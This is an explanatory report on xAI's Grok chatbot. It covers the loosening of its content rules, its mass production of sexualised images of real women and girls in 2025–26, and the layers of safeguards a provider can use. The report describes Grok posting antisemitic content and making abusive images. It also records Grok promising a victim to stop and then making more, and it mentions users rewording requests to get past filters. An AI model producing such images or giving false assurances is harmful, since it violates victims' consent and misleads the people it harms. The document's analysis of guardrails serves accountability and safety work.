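# Grok's relaxed content rules and whether large AI providers keep a first line of defence

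## Grok, content rules and the provider's first line of defence

Grok is an AI chatbot that answers questions, writes text, and makes and edits pictures. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in November 2023 and built it into X, the social network that used to be Twitter. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026 and later renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). Grok's makers promoted it as the chatbot for questions that rivals refuse to answer, and they loosened its content rules step by step. In December 2025 and January 2026, users had it sexualise photographs of real people, mostly women and girls. One campaign group estimated that it made about three million such images in eleven days.

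Sexualised pictures of a real person made or shared without that person's consent are called non-consensual intimate imagery. If the person is a minor, the pictures are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which many laws prohibit even when an AI generated it.

Many people had assumed that a large AI company would not let this happen. The company that builds an AI system and offers it to the public (the provider) can put safeguards between a user's request and a harmful output. These safeguards are the first line of defence because they act before any platform moderator, police officer or judge has something to look at. The Grok case raises the question of whether large providers can be relied on to keep them in place.

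### Three ways to reach Grok

People use Grok through a public account on X, through features inside X, and through a separate app and website. When a user tags the public account, @Grok, under a post, it replies publicly in the thread. In March 2025, heise online reported this new option in *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. The features inside X open from an icon in the navigation bar, according to X's help page. The app and website belong to SpaceXSI and follow its *Terms of Service* (2026), which exclude Grok on X, where X's terms apply instead.

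A conversation in the app is private by default. xAI told users in its *Consumer FAQs* (2025) that others can see a chat only if the user creates a link to it. Someone who makes a harmful picture there still has to share it outside the app to hurt anyone with it publicly.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how someone making such an image used to have to find a capable tool, get a photograph of the target, generate the picture in private and then post it publicly. Each step took effort, and there was a gap between making the picture and spreading it. With the public @Grok account, the tool is already on the platform, the photograph often is too, and the output is itself a public post. A safeguard therefore has to run before the reply appears, whereas in a private chat a check that runs a minute late may still stop the picture from spreading.

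The three routes also differ in strictness. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, tested the app, the website and the public account between November 2025 and January 2026. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rates the public account as less strict than the app and website, with more tolerance for stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories. But for sexual images, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European research group AI Forensics, reports that the app and website produced far more explicit pictures than Grok did on X, up to full nudity. Which route is stricter depends on the kind of content, so a clean result on one is weak evidence about the others.

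### Where a guardrail can sit

A guardrail is a safeguard in a system. Hany Farid, a digital-forensics researcher, sees no technical reason why xAI could not put guardrails on both the input and the output of its systems, as other companies have. In an image generator, the input is text and the output is an image. A provider can also build safeguards into the training data and the system prompt, and enforce its rules against accounts.

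An image model learns from a large collection of pictures, so if the developer first removes sexual material, the model has less to draw on when someone asks for it. xAI told users in 2025 that it filtered out material it did not want its models to learn from, and gave violent content as its example. A class action alleges that xAI skipped the standard filtering of sexual and abusive content that Google and OpenAI apply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Both claims could be accurate, since a company can filter out violent content without filtering out sexual content.

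Training filters matter most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the maker's control. Users can strip other restrictions from such a model fairly easily, and its maker generally can't see what they ask for, as Michigan Public (2026) notes in its coverage of a lawsuit against one such maker, Stability AI. Grok's current image tools are proprietary, and requests go through the company's own service, so the company can use every layer on the list.

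The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the provider gives the model before every conversation. It is the easiest guardrail to add or weaken. xAI, which has published code under the name SpaceXAI, posts prompts for both the chat assistant and the @Grok account. In July 2025, the programmer Willison pointed out that a line the company blamed for a run of antisemitic replies did not appear in the history of its published prompts. He also quoted an xAI engineer's account of an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. A prompt can also push the model towards compliance. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm suing on behalf of three victims, alleges that Grok's prompt included an instruction to assume good intent when a user's words pointed to someone young.

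Checks on text and images usually rely on classifiers, smaller models that sort material into allowed and forbidden. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reproduces a November 2026 statement in which SpaceXSI claims to use classifiers to check each request before Grok makes a picture, and each picture afterwards. Oregon, which sued that month, alleges that Grok lacked adequate filtering at both points, adequate testing before release, and independent evaluation. The company's statement is in the present tense, and most of the abuse dates from the previous winter, so the statement does not show that the filters were running when most of the abuse happened.

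Account enforcement acts on users rather than on the images they make. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids users from undressing real people in images, and violators risk suspension or termination. The company also reports suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. In January 2026 X limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers and, as Gizmodo reported, presented this as an extra layer of protection. Presumably a payment record makes a user easier to trace, but it does not itself block an image.

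### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a man finds a photograph of a colleague on X and asks Grok to change her outfit because he wants to humiliate her. Other people make similar requests for ordinary reasons, such as trying out a coat before buying it.

Filtered training data would limit how explicit the result could get, because a model trained on few nude images draws nudity badly. The model could still depict swimwear and underwear, since both are common in ordinary fashion photography. It could also still edit a real person's photograph, which is what the feature is for.

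Next, the model receives his request together with the system prompt. If the prompt forbids sexualising real people, the model can check both the words and the photograph against that rule, which gives it more context than a simple word filter has. But models follow instructions imperfectly, and an edit to the prompt can remove the protection.

The text check would stop a user who asked outright for nudity. If he asks for a change of clothes, the words alone are harmless, and the meaning depends on the photograph and the posts above it. Fontana and colleagues analysed whole conversations instead of single messages because Grok's reply alone is often not enough to tell whether an exchange was abusive.

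The output check is probably the strongest of the five because it examines the picture itself, however the request was worded. Pictures that stop short of nudity are harder to judge. A picture of a woman in a bikini passes most nudity filters, and the picture alone does not show that she is a real person or that she was wearing more clothing in the original photo.

A provider can close part of that gap by comparing the output with the uploaded photograph. Fontana and colleagues used an openly available model to do roughly this for some 50,000 conversations in which Grok had produced an image. The model flagged 2,643 as abusive requests that Grok had fulfilled; after human annotation, the researchers put the number at about 1,500. The comparison is therefore feasible with openly available tools, but a provider that blocked on this signal alone would also refuse many harmless edits.

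Account enforcement works against the man only if he keeps trying. The provider can then detect a pattern across requests that each look innocent and lock him out, but it cannot take back the first picture, which his colleagues may already have seen if it was posted in a public thread.

The deciding fact is whether the woman agreed, and no layer has that information. The provider can only refuse a whole category of requests and accept that this will also block people with good reasons. X eventually did so, announcing on 14 January 2026, as DW reported, that @Grok would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing for any user, including paying subscribers. The rule also prevents a user from having @Grok touch up her own beach photograph, but that seems a small loss.

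### What stands behind the first line

If the provider doesn't block an image, platform moderation is the next line of defence. Here the same group owned both the provider and the platform, so the second line was hardly independent of the first. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X promised in January to remove non-consensual nudity and CSAM. According to Oregon's Department of Justice, nearly 30 percent of the sexualised images of children identified in one study were still publicly accessible a week or more later.

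Moderators' older tool for detecting known CSAM does not work on newly generated images. A program computes a fingerprint, or hash, from each illegal image that investigators have confirmed, and platforms compare every upload with the list of fingerprints. The better systems still find a match after someone has resized or recompressed the file. This works well against old material, which circulates for years. But a generator produces what the City of Baltimore (2026), in its own suit against xAI, calls "novel content", which has no fingerprint yet. The source photograph is not on the list either, because it was an ordinary picture. Once someone reports the new image, adding its fingerprint to the database can block further copies, but the next request yields a different image. Catching a new image the first time therefore requires a classifier that estimates what a picture shows.

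App stores are the next line of defence after the platform. In January 2026, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X's app. Removal is imprecise, since it takes away the app's other functions and leaves the website running.

Police depend heavily on what providers send them. According to Oregon's complaint, which cites data that Congress received, xAI has made more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation since 2025. Fewer than 13,500 were actionable at first, because the rest lacked information investigators needed. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* makes the fair point that another such total, 73,000 reports, is evidence both that a filter works and that there is a lot of material to catch.

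Regulators move more slowly, and courts tend to come last. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) reported that Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November 2026 and New Mexico followed on 1 December. That was almost eleven months after the worst of the abuse. Penalties may well change what a provider does next, but nearly all of the protection for the person in the picture has to come from the provider's first line of defence.

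### The claim, and how to test it

The usual argument is that large AI providers will keep their safeguards out of self-interest, even when no one forces them to and others would not. A large provider has a reputation, a great deal of money and millions of users to lose. The anonymous maker of a nudification tool (an app, website or model for undressing people in photographs) has no name to protect and can reopen under another one.

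SpaceX had something to lose. MLex's *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* reports that the company disclosed a wide range of legal and regulatory risks around Grok when it prepared to sell shares in May 2026. Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* puts the reserve for probable litigation losses at roughly $530 million, part of it tied to complaints about sexualised images. The filing came after the scandal, so it shows that the company understood the risks by then, but it is little evidence of what the company expected when it released the feature.

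Self-interest can also lead a provider to relax its safeguards. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that Grok's AI features had about 117 million monthly users in March 2026, while OpenAI claimed more than 900 million a week for ChatGPT. A provider that far behind may gain more from offering what the leader refuses than it loses in reputation. Virginia's attorney general alleges in a complaint that xAI removed standard safeguards "to push its lagging product", as quoted by Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

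The claim therefore needs a test that looks at conduct and leaves professed values aside. No safeguard stops everyone, so the fair standard is whether it stops an ordinary user with no special skill. Common Sense Media's testers kept to that standard by leaving out sophisticated techniques. Three things are observable from outside:

1. **Safeguards are present at launch.** When the provider opens a feature to the public, the filters already work, and it has not left users to discover the gaps for it.
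2. **The provider keeps them when loosening would bring users.** This is the most telling of the three, because a safeguard that costs nothing reveals little about the company that keeps it. Motives are hard to prove, but anyone can see whether a provider ships a mode that its rivals refuse to offer.
3. **After a failure, the provider restores them fully.** "Fully" has to cover every access point. X's January restrictions at first applied to @Grok on X and not to the standalone app, according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*; a further update extended a block to all Grok products, but only in countries where such edits are illegal. It also has to mean that the fix survives a retest by outsiders. When Common Sense Media tried again on 15 January, its testers could still get revealing fakes of real people from a free account with little trouble.

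## How Grok's rules were loosened, from 2023 to December 2025

xAI announced Grok on 4 November 2023 and made looser refusals part of the sales pitch. The company described a chatbot with "a rebellious streak" and advised people who hate humour not to use it, as Fortune (2023) reported. The announcement, which TheWrap's *Elon Musk Launches X’s AI Tool Grok* quotes at greater length, also promised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems".

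Grok could not make pictures yet, so the guardrail being relaxed was its refusal to answer some questions. xAI did not say what counted as "spicy". Musk also had a political reason for relaxing the rules, since he thought rival chatbots were "woke". The psychologist Jordan Peterson soon made the same complaint about Grok. According to TechCentral, Musk blamed the training data, which he said came from an internet "overrun with woke nonsense".

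So the early Grok was probably less permissive than its marketing suggested, and xAI had little to tighten. But the marketing made it harder to tighten the rules later, because customers attracted by a promise not to refuse see each new refusal as a broken promise.

### The image generator of August 2024

On 13 August 2024, X announced an image generator for Grok that used a model from an outside supplier, Black Forest Labs. Only paying subscribers could use it (SiliconANGLE, *X slammed for lack of guardrails on Grok image generation*, 2024). On 15 August, people posted about Grok 166,000 times. Some of the pictures from the first week were violent, and others sexualised a real woman, showing Kamala Harris in a bikini. Musk called Grok "the most fun AI in the world", while critics called it reckless (Goldman, *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X’s chatbot*, 2024).

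Bloomberg described the images as deliberately unfiltered in an article that The Edge Malaysia (2024) republished. Farid told Bloomberg that mainstream image generators usually have guardrails in at least two of three places: the training, the text input and the image output. Grok did refuse some requests, including one from The Verge's testers for a naked woman, according to Startup Daily's *Elon Musk’s AI generator, Grok, is lacking filters*, although other users reportedly found ways to get nudity. Black Forest Labs' written rules prohibited child exploitation and pictures meant to hurt someone, but the company relied on users to obey them.

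About a week after the launch, Bloomberg's reporter saw Grok begin to refuse more requests for gore and explicit violence, though simple rewordings still got through. The refusals that Bloomberg noticed concerned violence, so they did nothing for people like Harris. X did not announce the change, and it did not answer Bloomberg's questions about what the rules were or how Grok worked. An unannounced rule is easy to drop, because nobody outside the company can be sure that it existed.

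Jack Brewster of NewsGuard, a misinformation tracker whose tests found Grok more compliant than two rival generators, objected to X putting the tool inside a social network, because doing so implicitly suggests that users share the images it makes. Fabian Offert, who studies visual AI at the University of California, Santa Barbara, pointed out that unrestricted image models already existed. Both points seem right, since X had put an existing capability in a new place.

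### Modes and personas

Early in 2025 xAI added "Unhinged Mode", a setting in which the chatbot drops its polite manner. This probably didn't require a new model, since a company can write a prompt that defines such a persona in an afternoon. 404 Media later found that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for several of its personas. One was "a crazy conspiracist" with theories about everything, whose task was to persuade users that a secret global cabal runs the world.

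A mode like this loosens the rules through the system prompt when the user switches it on. A reasonable defence is that an adult who chooses a rude chatbot has agreed to the rudeness, and nobody else has to listen. This was arguably the mildest step before December 2025, and xAI kept it. In September 2025, Business Insider (2025) described a chatbot that could switch between "sexy" and "unhinged". The defence does not apply to the @Grok account, which replies in public threads to people who never chose a mode.

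### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

xAI had already had one warning about changes to the system prompt. Earlier in 2025 Grok brought up "white genocide" in answers on almost any subject, and the company blamed a rogue employee who had tampered with the prompt, as Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, recounts. xAI also promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

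Over the 4 July weekend, xAI updated those published instructions to tell Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). @Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The company froze the account on the evening of 8 July, although people could still use the chatbot in private.

xAI's apology gave a narrower cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it explained, an update to code behind @Grok had accidentally brought back some old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the statement. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reproduces some of the instructions. In one of them, xAI told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are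 politically correct". They also led Grok to draw on existing X posts and mirror their tone, including posts by extremists.

Musk gave a different explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which moves some of the blame to users. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought the bigger question was whether users had prodded the chatbot into its rants or its instructions had been flawed all along. He added that it is hard to say what normal performance is for Grok, given Musk's vow to build a chatbot that does not shy from outrage, according to a summary of The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025). The instructions are the more likely cause, since the company itself blamed them. But the two causes also work together, because a hostile thread can push a chatbot into saying almost anything if it has been instructed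 to match the thread's tone.

Neither account explains why the posts were not blocked. An output check should catch praise of Hitler whatever the prompt contains, so either @Grok had no such check on its text or the check failed for most of a day.

xAI retreated further here than it had over images in 2024. It removed the old code, restructured the system around it and published the new prompt. The replacement was hardly neutral, though. xAI now wanted Grok to rely on its own "knowledge and values" instead of repeating the consensus, and to treat the media and X as biased by default, as The Decoder reported. A week after the posts xAI changed the prompts again. It had noticed that Grok, when someone asked for its surname, searched the web and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When someone asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. A new line required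 answers to come from independent analysis, as Willison (2025) noted.

The line about political incorrectness remained in at least one Grok prompt after the scandal. It appears, with the condition that such claims be well substantiated, in a copy of Grok 4's instructions that the GitHub user pre63 published in *Safety Instructions* and last edited on 9 December 2025. The chat assistant and the @Grok account have separate prompts, so xAI may have removed the line from one and left it in the other. In a February 2026 prompt, archived by elifuzz (2026) in *grok*, xAI no longer includes the line and tells Grok not to support slurs or tropes about any group.

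In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for voicing concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). A Ukrainian summary (Сизов, 2026, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*) names him as Devin Kim, who left in September 2025. According to his complaint, he repeatedly objected that xAI did not put safety first, and he worried that Grok could fuel discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. After the Hitler posts he worked on re-evaluating Grok's political bias. A former xAI engineer, apparently Kim, told the New York City Council about Grok's risks in October 2026 (Kang, 2026, *xAI Safety*). Kim stands to gain from the suit and no court has tested his account, but it fits what other former staff have said about the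 company.

### "Assume good intent"

The copy of Grok 4's instructions also contains the passage that critics attacked most in the winter of 2025–26. The instructions open with a block of safety rules that take priority over everything else. Grok must refuse a request that shows "clear intent" to do something on a list of forbidden activities, and should answer otherwise. The list begins with CSAM, including fictional depictions. xAI then told Grok to "assume good intent" and to avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence. For example, it said that ordinary words for a teenager or a girl do not necessarily mean the person is underage, and that an invoice made by AI is not necessarily a fraud.

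Salvaggio, a researcher on AI and the humanities, confirmed in January 2026 that the prompt was public and contained the line about young people. He argued that the line works as a definition, giving Grok grounds not to apply its rule against sexual images of minors when a request mentions someone young. He also argued that naming the words right next to "underage" could make the model focus on the connection, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. This may be true, but he offers no test of it, and the case against the line does not depend on it.

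The instruction has a sensible purpose. People use these words in novels, in school essays and about grown women, and a chatbot that treated each of them as a warning sign would refuse a great deal of harmless writing. The invoice example suggests that xAI was worried about overcaution more generally. Accepting some risk to avoid such refusals seems defensible for text, but the possible harms are very uneven for pictures, because a wrong refusal denies someone a picture and a wrong acceptance may create CSAM. When the person's age is in doubt, a presumption of good intent favours making the picture.

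The list of forbidden activities has another gap, which affects adults. It covers hacking, drugs, weapons and forged government documents, but not sexualised images of real people made without their consent. xAI had never written a rule protecting real adults from such images, so it had none to loosen. It also told Grok not to enforce any content policies beyond those listed, and said that fictional adult sexual content had no restrictions. The word "fictional" could exclude a photograph of a colleague, but Grok would have to infer that. Separate filters on the image tool may have blocked some of these images.

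By February 2026 xAI had reversed part of this. The archived prompt has no line about good intent and tells Grok to read ambiguous requests as non-sexual, which resolves doubt in favour of the person in the picture. But it tells Grok to decline sexual content about a minor only once the request is "explicitly clear", and adult sexual content is still unrestricted. xAI stands by the underlying standard in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), where the most basic safeguard is to have models decline requests "showing clear intent" to commit crimes.

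### The Washington Post investigation

The fullest account of why xAI loosened its rules on sexual material is *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Some sources spoke anonymously because they feared retribution. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to detailed questions.

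One of the documents is a waiver that xAI sent in the spring of 2025 to its human data team, which supervises the several hundred "AI tutors" whose labels help to train Grok. Staff had to accept that the work would expose them to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". The reporters have a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. The waiver alone does not prove that xAI loosened Grok's rules, because somebody also has to look at bad material to filter it out. The reporters rely on former staff for their account of what xAI wanted the labels for.

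The instructions for xAI's companions are the best evidence in the investigation that sexual content was a deliberate product decision. xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion in a short black dress, a few weeks after Musk's return to the company in 2025. The reporters obtained and verified source code from Grok's website that contains Ani's instructions. xAI told Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to be ready for explicit sexual talk at any time. It told other companions to leave users wanting more and to add a question or a story whenever the conversation stalled. A system prompt normally restrains a model, but xAI used it here to push the model towards sex and possessiveness, so no layer of defence had failed.

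The evidence for the motive is testimony. Musk left his government post in May 2025 and became a constant presence at xAI, sometimes sleeping at the office. According to two of the people, he repeatedly championed a new metric in meetings called "user active seconds", a fine-grained measure of how long people spent talking to the chatbot. Refusals tend to end conversations, so a company that tries to raise this metric has a reason to avoid them, even if nobody orders a filter removed.

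The rules for labelling changed in the same period. Three people recalled that xAI had originally advised several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material so that the chatbot would not learn to make it. Two said this had changed by the summer of 2025. One, who worked on the image generator, learned that it was now fine to label AI-made nudes. Another, who worked on audio, said the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence. A manager described a stream of lewd recordings, including things people had said to the chatbot in their Teslas. The reporters also describe a note in which human resources told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material, but do not say whether they have a copy.

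If these accounts are right, xAI weakened the guardrail that outsiders are least able to inspect, the model's training. Outsiders can read a published prompt and test a filter, but neither shows them what the labellers taught the model. Training also takes longer to fix than a prompt, which a company can rewrite in minutes, because a model that has learned to produce sexual material keeps that ability until the company retrains it.

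From the spring of 2025 onwards, the same image worker often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. That estimate deserves little weight because it is one person's impression of the requests that happened to reach them. But people clearly did make such requests. Users complained about them openly, and one post on X in June 2025 drew more than 27 million views.

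According to two of the people, X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities that might break the law. Safety staff also had trouble working out which team at xAI to contact. The investigation quotes none of the messages, though a dated warning would clarify much about who knew what.

xAI's own AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, again according to two of the people, when OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. The figure needs some care. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so its size is only indirect evidence about the image tools. Responsibility for other widespread harms lay with a small group of senior leaders for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. Three of them announced in early December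 2025 that they were leaving. The investigation gives no reasons for the departures, and they may have had nothing to do with image editing. The timing was bad in any case, because xAI lost much of its senior safety staff about three weeks before it put an editing button on X. It started recruiting for safety roles after the scandal.

### The "spicy" setting

In July 2025 xAI replaced its image model with Grok Imagine, which made pictures and videos and had a "spicy" setting. Musk later defended the company's standard by comparing it to an R-rated film. He said Grok would refuse anything illegal but, with adult settings on, would allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans" in the United States. He added that "adversarial hacking" might make Grok do something unexpected, in which case the company would fix the bug immediately.

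This standard permits nudity for imaginary adults, so it works only if the system can tell them from real people. But the same upgrade made Grok better at preserving a real person's face in an edited picture, according to the Canadian privacy regulator. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company that draws no hard line at unpleasant material has more grey areas to police. Some xAI workers told the same outlet that they had come across AI-generated CSAM.

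Who decided on the setting is in dispute, though nobody at the company has claimed that this named setting was added by accident. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that Virginia's lawsuit of November 2026 alleges Musk led a strategy of setting Grok apart with sexual content, and calls weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". Thirty-five attorneys general had used nearly the same phrase in a letter in January 2026, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and a target of Grok's images, told the Post that Musk used to show her messages in which he urged engineers to make Grok more "based", roughly meaning bolder and less politically correct. None of these sources is neutral, since St. Clair was in a custody dispute with Musk at the time and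 the states are trying to win a case.

### Image editing, from a tag to a button

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) shows that xAI expanded Grok's image tools in stages before December 2025, the date people often give for the opening of image editing to everyone on X. In December 2024 xAI replaced the outside supplier's model with its own, called Aurora, and offered it in the standalone app as well as on X. In March 2025 users could ask the @Grok account to make a picture from a text description, and about a month later they could ask it to edit an existing one. From then on, anybody could tag @Grok under a stranger's photograph and get an altered version in the thread. Common Sense Media dates the use of the account for sexual deepfakes to the summer of 2025.

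On 23 and 24 December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures across the site, including those posted by other people. The button sent users to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and then download it or post it on X. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that X did not ask the original poster for permission or notify them, and offered no way to opt out. Some artists said they would stop posting their work on X. Musk promoted the feature on Christmas Day with a video of a user adding two children to a photograph of a couple. His post invited people to try the feature but did not say why X had added it.

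Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the image features on X were also free at first, within daily limits. In August 2024 users had needed a paid subscription, a small barrier that was gone by Christmas 2025. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that Grok worked in a way "completely unlike" any other image-altering service.

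According to the Privacy Commissioner, most of the abuse that followed went through @Grok, the older route. The button probably mattered because millions of people learned from it that they could edit strangers' photographs.

The companies told the Commissioner that they had filters on requests and outputs before the scandal, including classifiers that looked for key words such as "child", and that they compared images with lists of known CSAM. But key words and lists of known images do little to stop a harmlessly worded request for a new picture. The companies had no process for checking whether the person in a picture had consented, and argued that this was the user's responsibility.

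They had also not examined the risk closely. X's privacy assessment covered Aurora, and X did not update it for Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after the launch. xAI assessed Grok in general but left out the @Grok account, reasoning that the account involved no new processing of data and only gave people another way to reach existing functions. The Commissioner rejected this because @Grok's pictures are public. In its assessment, xAI did mention that someone might use Grok to make images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. However, it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given the safeguards, and did not consider that many users might do it at once.

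X and xAI told the Commissioner that they began to investigate on 28 December, when they became aware that Grok was generating such images. They may have meant that week's flood of images. If they meant the problem itself, the claim is hard to believe, given the post with 27 million views six months earlier and the warnings that X's own staff describe. The companies tightened the rules in stages during January. When X finally updated its privacy assessment in March, it cited the episode as evidence that its incident response was effective.

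## The view that the provider must stop harmful output before it is made

X called its incident response effective based on what it had done after the pictures existed. Many legal scholars, child-safety organisations and privacy groups think a company that offers an image generator has a duty to stop harmful pictures before the system makes them, because nobody who acts later can prevent the harm as well.

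### The argument

Most rules for online platforms assume that users create material and the platform only stores and spreads it. The platform's job is then to remove illegal material and suspend the people who posted it. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that this division broke down once X added an image generator to its site. The user supplies a photograph and a sentence, but the sexualised picture does not exist until the company's model generates it.

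This also matters for liability. Section 230, a US law, shields internet companies from most lawsuits over what other people post. In *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, DiResta and Szóka (2026) point out that the shield does not cover content a company helps to develop, and they think Grok's edits fall into that category. The law is unsettled, though, and Salvaggio notes that some people want to extend the protection to generative AI.

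Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt, in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, hold that CSAM does harm as soon as it is created, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when someone shares it. If they are right, the case for stopping output before it is made is weaker for pictures of adults, at least when a man makes one in the private app and never shows it to anyone. The difference hardly matters for @Grok's public replies, which are shared as soon as they are made. The woman also got a notification for each reply, as DiResta and Szóka observe, so every new picture harassed her again.

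Privacy law gives a reason to object even to an image that nobody but the user sees. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* says that European authorities came to treat Grok's images as possibly unlawful processing of personal data, as well as a content moderation problem. On that reading, the wrong occurs when the system processes a woman's photograph without a legal basis.

All of these accounts hold that removal comes too late. The Take It Down Act, a US law of 2025, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the victim asks, but she has to find it first. DiResta and Szóka cite a lawyer's complaint that this puts the burden on the victim, and add that the law does not require Grok to refuse the same photograph next time. Victims' fears also continue after the image is gone. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, described her interviews with victims to Hendrix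 (2026), in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*. Some missed school or gave up activities, and many worried that a college or an employer would one day find the picture and not know whether it was real.

Prevention also takes much less effort from the provider than from anyone else. One change to a filter applies to every later request, while victims, police and courts must deal with pictures one at a time. Reuters journalists counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis in ten minutes on X, according to Hendrix. Pfefferkorn told him that only a tiny percentage of CSAM reports led to arrests and prosecutions, and that the US government had since moved many specialist investigators to immigration work. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue the people who create such images (Bloomberg Government, *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes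 Amid Furor Over Grok Images*, 2026). The bill would help some victims, but each would still have to identify the person and bring a case.

Blocking some pictures would have cost xAI almost nothing extra. Salvaggio points out that Grok already labelled certain images as unsuitable for work and hid them behind a click. xAI could have used the same image-recognition tool to block them.

When a user subscribes or spends more time on X, the company gains, while the woman in the picture bears a harm she never agreed to. Economists call harm like hers an externality. A company that doesn't pay for the harm has less reason to spend money on preventing it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, therefore wants responsibility to lie with "the companies that design, deploy, and profit from digital products" (*Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right*, 2026).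 X's paywall in January went against this aim by letting the company earn money from something it knew people were abusing.

### One bad picture or an ungated feature

A critic of Grok can object to a particular picture or to how easily anyone could get such pictures by asking. Just Security calls this second problem an "ungated generation pathway", meaning that the system has no effective check between a simple request and unlawful output.

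In *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, Landers, Cuevas and Craig include Ashley St. Clair's statement to CBS that Grok confirmed she did not consent and promised to stop making the images, then produced more of them, increasingly explicit. If the problem is each picture, X does its duty by deleting it and suspending whoever asked for it, but if the problem is Grok's ability to make such pictures, the company has to explain why Grok could make the next one. A chatbot's promise is only text, and it changes nothing unless the company has built something that connects a woman's objection to later requests for pictures of her.

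One harmful picture is weak evidence against a provider, because any filter sometimes lets something through. When ordinary requests from many users keep producing such pictures, the fault is in the product's design. Just Security compares this to product liability, where a court can hold a manufacturer responsible for a dangerous design.

It also explains the article's objection to X's geoblocking, which blocks certain edits only in countries that prohibit them. The article accepts that geoblocking reduces how many images people make in those countries. But the block depends on the user's location, so someone in a permissive country can still make a picture of a woman in Britain, and it can reach her colleagues within minutes.

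### Filters miss things and block good work

Pfefferkorn thinks xAI should have done far more, but she told Hendrix that stopping all such material is "not necessarily a slam dunk", partly because a model can produce explicit images that nobody asked for. Users also keep finding new ways around the guardrails of companies that act in good faith.

Cleaning the training data does not solve this. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described preliminary results from a team she works with in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). The team automatically removed about 94 percent of the training images for one concept, such as children, but the model could still combine that concept with another and draw a child wearing glasses. The example is innocent, but it suggests that a model can combine what little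 it has learned in ways its developer tried to prevent.

DiResta and Szóka warn that heavy penalties for every missed image would lead companies to suppress lawful material. A company penalized for wrongly allowing images but not for wrongly refusing them would be safest refusing anything doubtful. It would probably start with consensual adult material, which Pfefferkorn does not consider wrong in itself.

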